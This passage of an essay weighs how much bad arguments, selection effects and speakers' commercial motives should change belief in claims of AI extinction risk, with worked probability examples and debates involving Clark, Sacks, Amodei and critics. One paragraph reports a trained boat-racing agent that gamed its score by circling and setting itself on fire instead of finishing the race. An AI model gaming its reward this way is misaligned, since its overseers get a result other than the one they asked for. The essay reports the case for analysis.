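The clearest sign of a problem in the argument is a change of subject between premise and conclusion. Moving from "this book fails" to "there is no risk" turns a claim about a book into a claim about the world, which requires a further premise, perhaps that the book contains the best case anyone could make. A critic who believes that should say so, since it is a large claim that a reader of Grace or Shlegeris might dispute.

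A similar mistake is to treat objections to a policy as evidence against the danger. A worldwide ban might be ruinously expensive, unenforceable or useful to tyrants. Any of these would be a reason to oppose it, but none would make a superintelligence less dangerous. The mistake is easy to miss when a critic attacks the ban and then calls the danger exaggerated without discussing the machines themselves.

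The most common mistake among people who warn about superintelligence is to go straight from the danger to a shutdown, as though no other response existed. Another is to repair an argument without saying so. Someone who answers the stadium objection by adding a premise about open-ended goals may do so, but has also accepted that the original argument needed it. And when a defender says that the title would be true even if the arguments failed, it is fair to ask which arguments would have to fail before the defender became less confident. The 95% claim at least included a figure, which is why the commenters were able to show that it was wrong.

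## How far a bad argument should lower belief in its conclusion

People who answer the fearmongering charge often overstate their case. A bad argument doesn't make its conclusion false, but some of them also claim that it is no evidence either way. A LessWrong summary of Yudkowsky's post *Reversed Stupidity Is Not Intelligence* makes this stronger claim, saying that arguing against weaker advocates "proves nothing" because even the strongest idea attracts some weak advocates.

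A bad argument for a claim doesn't prove the claim false, but it is often evidence against it. Suppose a man thinks the bakery is shut because its lights are off, and his neighbour knows he has just walked past the door. If the bakery were shut, it would probably have a notice up, and he would probably have mentioned it. His neighbour therefore has slight evidence that he saw no notice, and so that the bakery is open.

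How much a bad argument should lower belief in its conclusion depends on who gave it, what that person could have said instead, and how it reached the listener. In the examples below, one bad argument lowers a credence of 10% to between 9.9% and 5.3%.

### Why a missing good argument counts

In *Updating on Bad Arguments*, Guive Assadi uses the example of the idea that the last common ancestor of octopuses and cuttlefish was intelligent, to which Assadi gives a credence of 0.1. A friend called Richard believes it. Richard is generally smart and reasonable, so there is a fair chance that he has a good argument, but the evidence he cites turns out to be irrelevant. Assadi concludes that the credence should now fall below 0.1.

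The reason is a theorem called the law of total probability. Let H be the claim and G the event that the listener hears a good argument for it. The listener either hears one or doesn't, so the probability of H has two parts:

> P(H) = P(H and G) + P(H and not G)

By the definition of conditional probability, P(H and G) is P(H | G) × P(G), and the other part splits in the same way:

> P(H) = P(H | G) × P(G) + P(H | not G) × P(not G)

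The prior is therefore a weighted average of the two possible posteriors. If one of them is above the average, the other must be below it. So anyone who would become more confident on hearing a good argument must become less confident on failing to hear one, unless they already knew which it would be. Rearranging the equation gives the size of the fall:

> P(H) − P(H | not G) = [P(H | G) − P(H)] × P(G) / P(not G)

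When no good argument comes, belief in the conclusion should fall by the amount a good argument would have raised it, multiplied by the odds of hearing one. If a good argument was almost certain to come, its absence can lower belief a great deal, even if hearing it would have raised belief only slightly.

A "good" argument here means one good enough to raise the listener's confidence in its conclusion. It need not be sound, and people can find good arguments for false claims.

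Suppose a reader gives a claim a prior of 10% and goes to hear an able advocate. If the claim is true, the advocate has a 0.6 chance of producing a good argument. If it is false, the chance is 0.2. Over a thousand such claims, the results would look like this:

| | Claim true | Claim false | Total | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good argument | 60 | 180 | 240 | 25% |
| Bad argument | 40 | 720 | 760 | 5.3% |
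| All | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 10% |

A good argument raises the reader's credence to 25%, and a bad one lowers it to about 5.3%. The weighted average, 0.24 × 25% + 0.76 × 5.3%, is 10% again.

The calculation is sometimes easier in odds. The able advocate is twice as likely to give a bad argument when the claim is false (0.8) as when it is true (0.4), so a bad argument halves the odds that the claim is true, from 1 to 9 down to 1 to 18. The same argument would lower a reader's belief from 50% to 33%, or from 90% to about 82%. The figures here are invented, and nobody has measured how often true claims get good arguments.

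Now suppose the advocate usually argues badly, with a 0.25 chance of giving a good argument if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false. A bad argument from this person lowers the credence from 10% to only about 9.4%, and a good one would raise it to about 12%. Assadi makes the same comparison between a world expert on the evolution of cephalopods and a layman who is known to argue badly.

A bad argument should lower belief in its conclusion only to the extent that its advocate would be more likely to argue badly if the conclusion were false than if it were true. If the advocate would argue well for any claim, or badly for any claim, the quality of the argument is no evidence about the conclusion.

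### What the listener already knew

Menon (2026), in *Arguments*, rejects Assadi's conclusion. He would treat a bad argument as no evidence about the idea, and would instead lower his opinion of the friend's reliability on the topic. This follows if a good argument is equally likely whether the claim is true or false, which he proposes to assume. But on that assumption a good argument shouldn't persuade anyone either, so a listener who is open to persuasion by good arguments can't consistently treat their absence as uninformative.

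Menon is right that a bad argument can be evidence about the speaker, but it can be evidence about the claim at the same time. Suppose the listener thinks Richard is equally likely to be the able advocate or the poor one. After a bad argument, the listener's credence in the claim falls from 10% to about 7.4%, while the probability that Richard is able falls only from 50% to 49%, because even an able advocate would usually fail to find a good argument for a claim that is probably false. With some other numbers, the probability that Richard is able would fall further.

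A commenter under the LessWrong copy of Assadi's post raised a more serious difficulty by asking whether the prior of 0.1 already takes into account that Richard disagrees. A sensible person's belief in something is usually a little evidence for it. Assadi conceded that the order matters, but thought the credence should still end up below 0.1, provided the listener already knew that some smart people held Richard's view.

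Learning Richard's opinion and then hearing his bad argument for it can raise or lower credence in it overall. If his opinion alone raises the credence from 10% to 15%, the bad argument then lowers it to about 8% if he is an able advocate, but only to about 14% if he is a poor one. So someone who learns from a clumsy newspaper article that a respected scientist believes the extinction claim may reasonably end up a little more worried than before. A reader who already knew the scientist's opinion has only the clumsy argument to take into account.

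Sometimes bad reasoning cancels earlier evidence without counting against the claim itself. *Reversed stupidity sometimes provides useful information*, a reply to Yudkowsky's post, imagines two Mormon archaeologists. One reports evidence that Native Americans descend from ancient Israelites, and the other that Zulus descend from Australian aborigines. The reply gives the Zulu paper more weight, because no known religious belief explains why anyone would write it. If it then emerged that many Mormons find the Zulu claim in their scripture, the paper would lose that advantage, but the claim would be no less likely than before anybody proposed it. The reply also quotes a similar example from Yudkowsky, in which embarrassing flying-saucer cults would exist with or without aliens and so are no evidence against them. Both examples are consistent with Assadi's theorem, which requires belief to fall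 only when the listener had some hope of hearing something better.

The economist Bryan Caplan's rule of thumb, in Econlib's *The Bayesian Prisoners' Dilemma*, is to ask whether new evidence is stronger or weaker than you would have expected. When a great mind produces mediocre arguments, he writes, you should be "actively repelled". His example is a very intelligent friend whose steady stream of Twitter links in favour of "social justice" has lowered his opinion of the movement.

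One of Caplan's commenters, Peter Gerdes, pointed out an exception to the rule. A new study may be weaker than most studies supporting a claim and still support it, if you hadn't expected another study so soon. Gerdes also doubted the example, because people on social media almost never make the best case they can. They post largely to affect their standing with other people. If that is true of Caplan's friend, Caplan can infer little from the links about what the friend would say if asked for the best available defence.

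Even people who are trying to persuade may leave out their best evidence. *Bad arguments as evidence*, another forum post, suggests that people often give an argument because it seems more respectable than the experience that actually convinced them. The author remembers defending forests with arguments, when the real reason was partly having been in them and found them incredible. In the post's AI example, someone says that AI will improve explosively because nobody knows how fast a new feedback loop will go. This is a poor argument, since new feedback loops appear all the time and rarely destroy the world. But the speaker may have intuitions drawn from many observations, may have forgotten the details of a much better argument, or may trust somebody else.

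A bad argument should lower a listener's belief in its conclusion less if people with good evidence often argue badly, because a bad argument is then likely even when the claim is true. The post recommends asking people how they reached their conclusion. If their answer is no better than their argument, the listener has a stronger reason to lower that belief.

### When somebody has chosen the argument

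Many readers first meet the arguments for the extinction claim in the writings of its critics, who choose which arguments to discuss. Yudkowsky shows why this matters in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences. In his example, a coin lands heads either two thirds or one third of the time, with both equally likely at the start. Yudkowsky flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. He then asks how likely it is that the coin favours heads.

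Yudkowsky answers that it could be almost anything, depending on how he chose which flips to report. If he picked those three flips before looking, the probability is 89%. If he would have named three heads whenever there were at least three, it is 59%. If he reported every head, then the other seven flips were tails, and the probability is 6%. The listener has to consider both the flips and the rule Yudkowsky used to choose them.

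The same goes for bad arguments. Suppose that there are ten arguments for a claim, each with a 0.6 chance of being good if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false, and that they succeed or fail independently. A critic reads all ten, looking for a bad one, and reports it. If the claim is true, the chance that at least one of the ten is bad is 1 − 0.6^10, or about 0.994. If the claim is false, it is almost exactly 1. The posterior is therefore:

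> (0.1 × 0.994) / (0.1 × 0.994 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 0.099

The reader's credence should fall only from 10% to about 9.9%, because the critic would have found a bad argument whether or not the conclusion was true. A reader who mistakenly treated the argument as drawn at random would go down to 5.3%, which is far too low. Even an honest critic may pick out a bad argument, because a ridiculous argument is more fun to write about than a dull and careful one.

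If the critic instead reported that all ten arguments were bad, credence in the claim would fall from 10% to about 0.01%, because that report is 1,024 times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true. So critics who want to change readers' minds should state how many arguments they examined and how they chose them.

But these results depend heavily on the arguments being independent, and arguments for the extinction claim are not. Many share premises, such as that a network with the wrong aims can behave well in training. In the extreme case, all ten rest on one premise and are all good or all bad together. The critic can then find a bad argument only if all ten are bad, so searching gives no advantage. A report of one bad argument lowers the credence to 5.3%, a larger drop than if the arguments were independent. A report that all ten are bad adds no further information, so it also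 lowers the credence to 5.3%, which is a smaller drop than with independent arguments.

Real cases are in between, so the reader has to find out where the fault is. If it is in a premise that the other arguments need, they all fail, but if it is peculiar to one argument, as with MIRI's comparison with lottery tickets, the others may still hold. Five newspaper articles that repeat one weak argument from a book should count as one failure. A reader who halved the odds for each article would wrongly lower a credence of 10% to about 0.3%.

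Advocates also select arguments, usually their best. *Biased information as anti-information*, a page of notes on the pseudonymous writer Gwern's website, includes a calculation by someone called nshepperd. It assumes that the quality of arguments follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2, centred on 1.05 if the claim is true and on 0.95 if it is false. An advocate presents four arguments that score between 1.07 and 1.10. Taken at face value, all four favour the claim, since they are above the centre of both curves. But if they are the best four of ten, they are only 0.40 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, because the best four of ten arguments for a true claim would be expected to score higher. A prior of 10% would fall to about 4%. If the advocate had only six arguments to choose from, the same four would be 1.29 times as likely if the claim is true as if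 it is false, and the prior would rise to about 12.5%.

Fairly good arguments can count against a claim if the advocate had plenty to choose from, as someone who has been collecting arguments for decades would. But Yudkowsky warns against using an advocate's selection of arguments as an excuse to dismiss all unwelcome evidence. He also points out that people who already know both sides' best arguments learn little from a speaker leaving some out.

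### How people respond to weak evidence

Psychologists have found that people sometimes lower their belief in a claim after hearing weak evidence for it, because they expected something stronger. They call this the weak evidence effect. For example, a juror may become more inclined to think a defendant innocent if the prosecutor calls only one witness, whose evidence is circumstantial.

Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, tested the explanation with a game called the Stick Contest. Two contestants can see five sticks, each between one and nine inches long, that are hidden from a judge. One contestant wants the judge to decide that the sticks' average length is more than five inches, and the other wants the opposite verdict. Each contestant may show the judge only one stick. The judge knows the rules and what each contestant wants.

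If the contestant arguing for "longer" shows a six-inch stick picked at random, it is weak evidence for "longer". But if it is the longest of the five, and all lengths up to six inches were equally likely for the other four, those four would average about 3.5 inches and the whole set about 4.

The 723 participants who completed the task and passed the attention checks first looked at an example set of sticks and said which ones each contestant would choose to show. They then acted as judges, giving their opinion on a slider after seeing a stick. About 67% had expected contestants to show their strongest evidence. After seeing weak evidence, these people moved against the speaker, to an average of 34.7 on a scale where 50 is neutral, while the others averaged 50.1.

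We would expect this result from Assadi's argument, but the experiment has limits. Barnett and colleagues measured people's expectations but did not change them, so the two groups may have differed in some other way, such as how hard they were thinking. Everyone also considered the contestants' choices before judging, which may have encouraged them to think about why a contestant would show a particular stick. Several statistical models fitted the answers, and the one that used participants' expectations was only slightly better than the rest. Outside the laboratory, there is also no known maximum like the length of the longest possible stick, so a reader of a book about superintelligence has to guess how strong an argument could be before anybody has built a superintelligent system.

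In a more natural example, Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Damned by Faint Praise*, asked 95 students at Cardiff University to rate an application from a boy called James to study mathematics. Some then read a reference that praised him only for being punctual and trying to look smart. Their ratings fell when the reference came from the teacher who had taught him mathematics for his final school exams, but didn't change reliably when it came from a tutor who met him once a term. The statistical evidence for a difference between these two groups was fairly weak. When the teacher had already praised James's mathematical ability, the remark about punctuality raised the ratings slightly.

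James's punctuality isn't evidence that he is bad at mathematics. What hurts him is that a mathematics teacher had nothing to say about his mathematics. Harris and colleagues express this as an inequality. If n is the event that the referee doesn't mention his ability, and h is the hypothesis that he has it, silence counts against him when:

> P(n | h) < P(n | not h)

The tutor's silence is about equally likely either way, so it is weak evidence. The students also estimated these probabilities. Of the 62 who read only the weak reference, 58 gave estimates that satisfied the inequality, and none of the other four lowered their rating. Four people are too few to show much, but the result is in the expected direction.

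Harris, Corner and Hahn (2013), in *James is polite and punctual (and useless)*, describe the inference as an implicit argument from ignorance, an argument from the absence of evidence. Such arguments can be reasonable. Their earlier paper gives the example of a railway timetable. If Oxford isn't on it, we can infer that the train doesn't stop there, because a timetable lists every stop. If the timetable might be incomplete, the inference is weaker.

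### Whether a popular book is the best case

A reader who finds the arguments in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* unconvincing has to decide whether the book contains the best case for its thesis. If it does, the reader's belief in the thesis should fall considerably, but it should fall much less if the book is a simplified version for the general public.

There are good reasons to expect the book to make the best case for its thesis. Yudkowsky and Soares say in *Resources for Introduction*, on the book's website, that readers need only the book, which contains "the entire core argument". They had worked on the subject for many years and had every reason to include their best arguments. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes looking forward to a clear explanation of why experts are so worried, partly because Yudkowsky had more than twenty years' experience, and being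 disappointed. Even Shlegeris, who rejected the thesis, wrote in *I enjoyed most of IABIED* that it was hard to imagine someone else writing a much better book. He also read some of the online material and thought it was somewhat worse than the book.

In *Eliezer and I wrote a book*, Soares describes the book as concise, about 60,000 words long, and meant for a broad audience. That is not much room for a dispute that has filled millions of words online. The book's website has longer answers to objections that the book "couldn't do justice to". Collier, in *More Was Possible*, thinks the book is much less coherent than Yudkowsky's old blog posts, and advises newcomers who want "the real argument" to read those instead. She disagrees with that argument too, but says it makes sense on its own terms.

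Her main example is the radical jump in ability that she thinks the book's case requires. She complains that the book gives it only two sentences in the introduction. (Yudkowsky told her that his arguments don't depend on it.) Shlegeris describes a related gap. He has some sympathy with the claim that a superintelligence built with current techniques, in a world like today's, would kill everyone. But superintelligence may arrive decades from now, after researchers have had long experience with powerful AI that misbehaves. The book's conclusion therefore also requires that these differences don't matter, and he says the book has almost nothing about this premise. MIRI's people have debated it with Shlegeris and his colleagues elsewhere, so the gap in the book is poor evidence that they have no argument.

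The book looks like a serious attempt at the core of MIRI's case but a poor guide to how well MIRI can answer informed objections. If a reader finds the basic argument bad, something close to the able advocate's figures seems right, and a credence of 10% in the book's thesis might fall to between 5% and 6%. If the only problem is that the book skips an objection, the poor advocate's figures fit better, because a short popular book would skip many objections even if good answers existed. The same credence would then fall to about 9.4%, and the reader should look for MIRI's answer before going lower. A reader who can't tell which sort of book it is, and gives each possibility equal weight, would end up at about 7.4%.

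A reader who already knows the old posts and the later debates should hardly change their mind. The book is one more version of a case they have already judged, and its omissions don't suggest that no better version exists.

How far to lower belief also depends on which claim the reader is revising. Collier reports that most AI safety researchers have important disagreements with MIRI and are much less convinced that a single AI will suddenly become able to defeat all of humanity. Their reasons for worry are partly different, and Yudkowsky and Soares were not trying to present them. So even if the book is the best available case for near-certain extinction, it may not be the best case for a substantial chance of it. Collier found the book's arguments bad but says she still takes superintelligence seriously as a danger. Shlegeris would readily support the weaker claim that nobody knows whether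 humanity will survive.

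## What a speaker's motive and tone can show

Some warnings about superintelligence come from nonprofits such as MIRI, but many of the most prominent now come from people who sell AI. Critics often respond by pointing out what these people stand to gain, or how frightened they sound, without addressing their arguments. That can be a mistake, but it can also be sensible.

### From a post on X to a theory of the industry

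In October 2025 Jack Clark, who co-founded Anthropic and runs its policy work, published a speech called *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*. He said that as a child he saw creatures in his dark bedroom, but when he turned on the light they were clothes on a chair. With AI, he said, people had turned on the light and found a real creature, and some were now spending a great deal of money to persuade everyone that it was only clothes. He was "deeply afraid" but also optimistic that people could get AI to work for them. He mainly asked the public to force companies like his to publish more, such as economic data for people worried about jobs and details of misaligned systems for people worried about misalignment.

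David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI "czar", replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Regulatory capture is an industry gaining control of the rules that are supposed to restrain it. Sacks seems to have meant the kind in which a large company asks for rules that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow. He also said Anthropic was chiefly to blame for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups, according to Lee (2025) in *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A duty to publish data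 would be a rather weak barrier against small competitors, but Sacks was complaining about more than one speech.

By autumn 2026 critics were offering several explanations for why AI companies warn about extinction. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) describes the main ones. One is that the warnings are advertising, since an AI that could kill everyone must also be capable enough to run an office. Another is that they draw newspaper coverage away from plagiarism and water use. The most popular is still regulatory capture, in which only a few well-connected companies end up with permission to build the dangerous product.

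Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, asks why three multibillionaires would all agree that their own products might be too dangerous. Lennard says they may want to attract investment, but mainly argues that talk of extinction, whatever the executives believe, conveniently lets them avoid discussing the harm AI already does. Lennard also found the timing suspicious, because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. Ball thinks the industry has cultivated a myth of super-smart men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and has done it so well that the men now seem to believe it.

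Sacks, who had left the czar's job in March 2026 but still led the president's council of science advisers, repeated his charge when Amodei called for a slowdown that September. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports his answer that the companies were the frontier, so they could simply agree not to build superintelligence. He said they didn't need an exemption from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", or an approval process in place of ordinary product liability. At the end of November Amodei published a fuller plan, which *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) summarises. The plan included mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators inside the labs, government power to block training, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to develop the next one. Sacks called this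 regulatory capture too, saying it would impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and small developers can't.

### Explaining a belief without refuting it

The genetic fallacy is judging a statement true or false by its origin rather than the support for it. C. S. Lewis described a common version in a 1941 essay and named it "Bulverism" after its imaginary inventor, Ezekiel Bulver. At five, Bulver heard his father maintain that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother replied, "Oh you say that because you are a man." Bulver concluded that he need never refute anybody, because he could assume that his opponents were wrong and explain how they had become so silly.

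The father was right about triangles, and he would still have been right if he had been vain. Lewis's other example is a man who calculates that he has a large bank balance. Someone who suspects wishful thinking can't confirm it by studying the man's psychology. They have to check his arithmetic, and it is worth asking why he made a mistake only if they find one.

Sacks's 2025 post is Bulverism if he meant that Anthropic's profit from talking about a danger shows there is none. He may have meant only that Anthropic was trying to hurt its competitors, which could be true whether or not superintelligence is dangerous. Ball comes closer to the fallacy when he writes that the real counter-argument concerns the framing rather than the numbers or probabilities. A reader could accept his whole history of how the industry shaped the debate and still not know whether the chance of extinction is one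 in ten or one in a million.

The fixed-cost objection to Amodei's plan is a real argument about the policy, and it doesn't depend on his motives. If the rules would ruin small companies, they would do so whatever his reasons for proposing them. Whether they would depends largely on where a law set its threshold, since rules for only the very largest developers would cost nothing to a firm that customises a small model. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially those that people can download and alter, so there would be pressure to lower the threshold.

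### When the listener has only the speaker's word

Lewis's bank example works because anybody can do the sum. Suppose instead that the man says he has a large balance but won't show anyone his accounts. His listener has only his word, so it matters a good deal whether he is trying to borrow money.

So motive matters to testimony, where the listener relies on the speaker's word, and not to an argument the listener can check. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, give the example of medical advice, which deserves more trust from a doctor than from an anonymous blog. They explain the difference with Bayes' theorem, the rule for changing a credence in the light of evidence. In terms of odds, for a claim h and evidence e, it is:

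> P(h | e) / P(not h | e) = [P(e | h) / P(e | not h)] × [P(h) / P(not h)]

The first bracket on the right is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. When the evidence is someone's statement, both probabilities depend on how reliable the speaker is.

Suppose a reader thinks the extinction claim is 10% likely to be true and then hears an AI executive endorse it. The numbers in this example are invented. An honest expert would have an 80% chance of endorsing the claim if it were true and a 20% chance if it were false. A shill would endorse it either way, because that helps the company. The reader can't tell which the executive is and thinks each equally likely, so the executive's chance of endorsing the claim averages out to 90% if it is true and 60% if it is false.

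| Speaker | Endorses the claim if true | Endorses it if false | Reader's credence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known honest expert | 0.8 | 0.2 | 31% |
| Executive who may be either | 0.9 | 0.6 | 14% |
| Known shill | 1 | 1 | 10% |

Meanwhile, the probability that the executive is a shill rises from 50% to 79%, because an honest expert would usually decline to endorse a claim that is probably false. The reader ends up, without contradiction, much more suspicious of the executive and slightly more worried about AI.

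A reader who puts the risk at 10% should still put it at 10% after hearing a warning from a known shill. A motive can make a warning worthless as evidence of danger, but the warning is evidence of safety only if the speaker would be *more* likely to give it when the danger is unreal. Hahn and colleagues mention liars as a case of this sort, because what a reliable liar says is probably false. A company that warns of danger for profit would give the same warning whether or not the danger was real. A reader who drops from 10% to 2% after learning about Anthropic's stock market plans has therefore made a mistake, unless much of the original 10% rested on Anthropic's word.

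Hahn and colleagues also predict that an argument's source and content multiply each other's effect, and they found this pattern in two experiments. Suppose the executive reports stronger evidence, such as an internal test result that an honest expert would report with a probability of 0.8 if the claim were true but only 0.05 if it were false. The report would raise the reader's credence from 10% to 64% if it came from a known honest expert. The same report from the doubtful executive would raise it only to 16%, hardly more than the vague endorsement did.

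Some of the AI companies' best evidence is about models that nobody outside can use. They can address this problem by letting other people check their findings. VandeHei and Allen report that Anthropic disclosed in late November 2026 that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. Experts pointed out that the attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but cryptographers were alarmed enough to form an emergency review group. Anthropic may well have enjoyed the publicity, but that has no bearing on whether the attack works. A working attack is evidence of what the models can do, though not of what goals they would pursue.

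Clark's speech mixes the two kinds of support. When he says he is sure the pile of clothes is coming to life, his listeners have only his word for it. But he also describes a program that he and Amodei wrote about at OpenAI in 2016, which was supposed to win a boat race in a video game. Instead, it learned to score more by circling in the middle of the course, hitting the same barrel again and again and setting itself on fire, and it never finished the race. OpenAI published a recording, so a viewer can see that training produced the wrong behaviour without trusting Clark. But the viewer can't see how many other trained boats finished the race. As with Yudkowsky's coin, a speaker with an interest may choose which examples to show, which is a reason to look for others.

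### Alexander's tests for a corporate plot

If the case for the extinction claim must rest partly on testimony, readers need a way to judge how much motive has distorted it. Alexander suggests asking whether people with no stake agree, whether the belief came before the stake, and whether the supposed plot would benefit the plotters. He thinks the plot stories fail all three tests and are "clearly false".

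Alexander's main evidence that people with no commercial interest share the concern is a 2024 survey in which Grace and her colleagues questioned 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences. Most were academics with no company affiliation. By his account, over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and 72% wanted safety research to get higher priority. The first figure may depend on the wording, since Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) found in the previous round that the share giving at least 10% ranged from 38% to 51% across questions.

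AI Impacts' *FAQ* addresses at length whether worried people are more willing to answer such surveys, using the 2023 round, in which 2,778 of about 20,000 invited researchers took part. The invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, and about 95% of those who answered one question finished the survey. Among respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, the median chance of extinction or a similar outcome was 5%, the same as for the whole group. Alexander's argument depends on comparing industry and academic researchers, and both groups gave medians of at least 5%.

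This is good evidence that people without shares in AI companies also worry, but weaker evidence that the worry is correct. The category "very little" includes people who can't remember ever thinking about the question, and their 5% is hardly an expert judgement. Grace herself says there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable. One participant, Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam, later regretted taking part, and complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the questions gave no mechanism for extinction. And if Ball is right that the industry has set the terms of debate for everyone, academics may have adopted its story even though they don't share its profits. Their agreement would then be weaker evidence than it seems, because they wouldn't have reached it independently.

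*Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports a survey in which only 3% of researchers said they were *most* worried about an out-of-control AI threatening human existence, while 11% named malicious use and 9% misinformation. This need not contradict Grace's survey, which asked a different question. Someone can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about misinformation, which is already here. The result counts against the idea that researchers in general are preoccupied with extinction, an impression Alexander's figures might give on their own.

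Alexander also names Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun for their work on deep learning and began warning about AI in 2023. He writes that neither was affiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton had only just left Google, so he belongs with the people who gave up an interest. That group includes Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Coxon probably gave up millions too.

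People rarely give up that much to repeat a slogan they don't believe, so these cases are strong evidence of sincerity. They don't show how common the belief is inside the companies, because people who resign over a danger almost certainly believe in it. Sincerity also doesn't make someone an expert on extinction. Ball complains, with some justice, that journalists didn't ask enough about why a 27-year-old junior researcher would know the answer, and assumed that the people who make the technology must know best.

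Amodei's concern about superintelligence came before his commercial interest in AI. In October 2013, when he didn't work in the technology industry, he was discussing the risk that superintelligence would destroy humanity. Alexander links to a 62-page record of Amodei's debate about strategy with Yudkowsky and others. In 2017, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, Amodei said on a podcast that he mainly worked on safety and hoped that organisations building AI could cooperate instead of racing. He hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested to OpenAI's executives that a coalition of AI labs might eventually work with an international body. Hedley recalls that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept asking how the company would raise more money and win.

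This makes it very hard to believe that Amodei invented the danger to sell Claude, or that he thought of coordination only once it suited Anthropic. His interests may still have had an effect since then. A person can form a belief honestly, build a company around it and then find it hard to change their mind. The company can also affect when they speak, which dangers they emphasise and what rules they propose.

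Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, develops this possibility most fully. Karpf is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, and agrees with him that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was in the lead when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, had been profitable for two quarters in a row, and was telling investors about a possible market of $30 trillion. A slowdown might benefit the leading company, depending on how the slowdown worked. Alexander's evidence about 2013 doesn't answer this point, because Karpf isn't accusing Amodei of lying. Karpf concludes that Amodei shouldn't be the one who decides the pace, and someone who fully accepts the extinction claim could agree.

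**Whether the plot would work.** Alexander thinks such plots would be "incredibly dumb", and events in the months after Amodei's first appeal partly support him. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) said the warnings met political intransigence in Washington. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported that by late October AI's leaders were becoming a "monumental political liability". Eleven weeks after the appeal, VandeHei and Allen counted no new laws and no real enforcement. Lennard acknowledges that AI stocks fell during the September warnings, which would be a poor result if the warnings were meant as advertising.

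However, plots can fail, so the question is what the companies could reasonably have expected. Sacks thought in 2025 that Anthropic was getting its way in the states. A few days of falling share prices can have many causes, and Anthropic's own shares weren't yet on the market. Some of the alleged plots are also more plausible than others. A company that wanted to advertise a powerful product could boast about its power without adding that it might kill the customers, so the advertising story looks the weakest of the three to cynics and defenders alike. Regulatory capture makes more sense, because it could be very profitable if Congress ever passed the right law.

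Sacks's advice to slow down without asking for anything in return is in effect another test, since following it would cost the companies money. Amodei answers that only a law can make everyone comply. That is a reasonable answer, because a company that stopped alone might hand the lead to a less careful rival. Anthropic has still gone a little way towards passing Sacks's test. VandeHei and Allen report that it had pushed back its release schedule and delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. That delay is a real but small sacrifice, about equally consistent with sincere worry and with a modest effort to look sincere.

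### The same tests for the critics

Some people who dismiss the danger have money at stake too. According to Alexander, LeCun runs an AI company worth $3 billion. Sacks and Andreessen are venture capitalists.

Plenty of people without such an interest also think the fear is overblown. Ceglowski had no AI company to protect, and Ball and Lennard are journalists who dislike the industry. Even on Alexander's figures, a large minority of researchers put the risk below 10%. The critics therefore pass the test of outside agreement about as well as the companies do, so the test does little to settle which side is right.

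It is harder to say whether the critics' belief came before their financial interest. LeCun was dismissing the danger before he founded his company, but at the time he worked for Meta, which was also building AI. The critics clearly do worse on the third test. People who invest in AI startups gain directly from lighter rules and calmer customers, whereas an executive who warns of extinction needs a rather elaborate plan to profit from it. If motive were a good reason to reject a claim, it would be a better reason to reject Sacks's claim than Clark's.

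But it is a reason to discount only their word. Anyone can examine LeCun's argument about gradual safeguards. A person's trade also doesn't determine which side they take. Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that when Sacks attacked Anthropic in 2025, Hoffman, who also invests in technology companies, defended it.

### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

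The distraction charge implies that people who hear about extinction will care less about the harm AI does now. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this prediction in three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first, in February 2024, included 3,000 Americans; the second, in May, included 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and the third, in June, included 4,800 Americans.

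Hoes and Gilardi assigned participants to one of four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. They had used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the texts would differ in topic but not in writing quality. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, participants also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how large the impact would be.

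The extinction headlines did make people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The distraction charge predicts that ratings of immediate harms should fall at the same time. These are the changes in those ratings among people who read the extinction headlines:

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Change | Adjusted P value |
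|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | First | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability (1 to 5) | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
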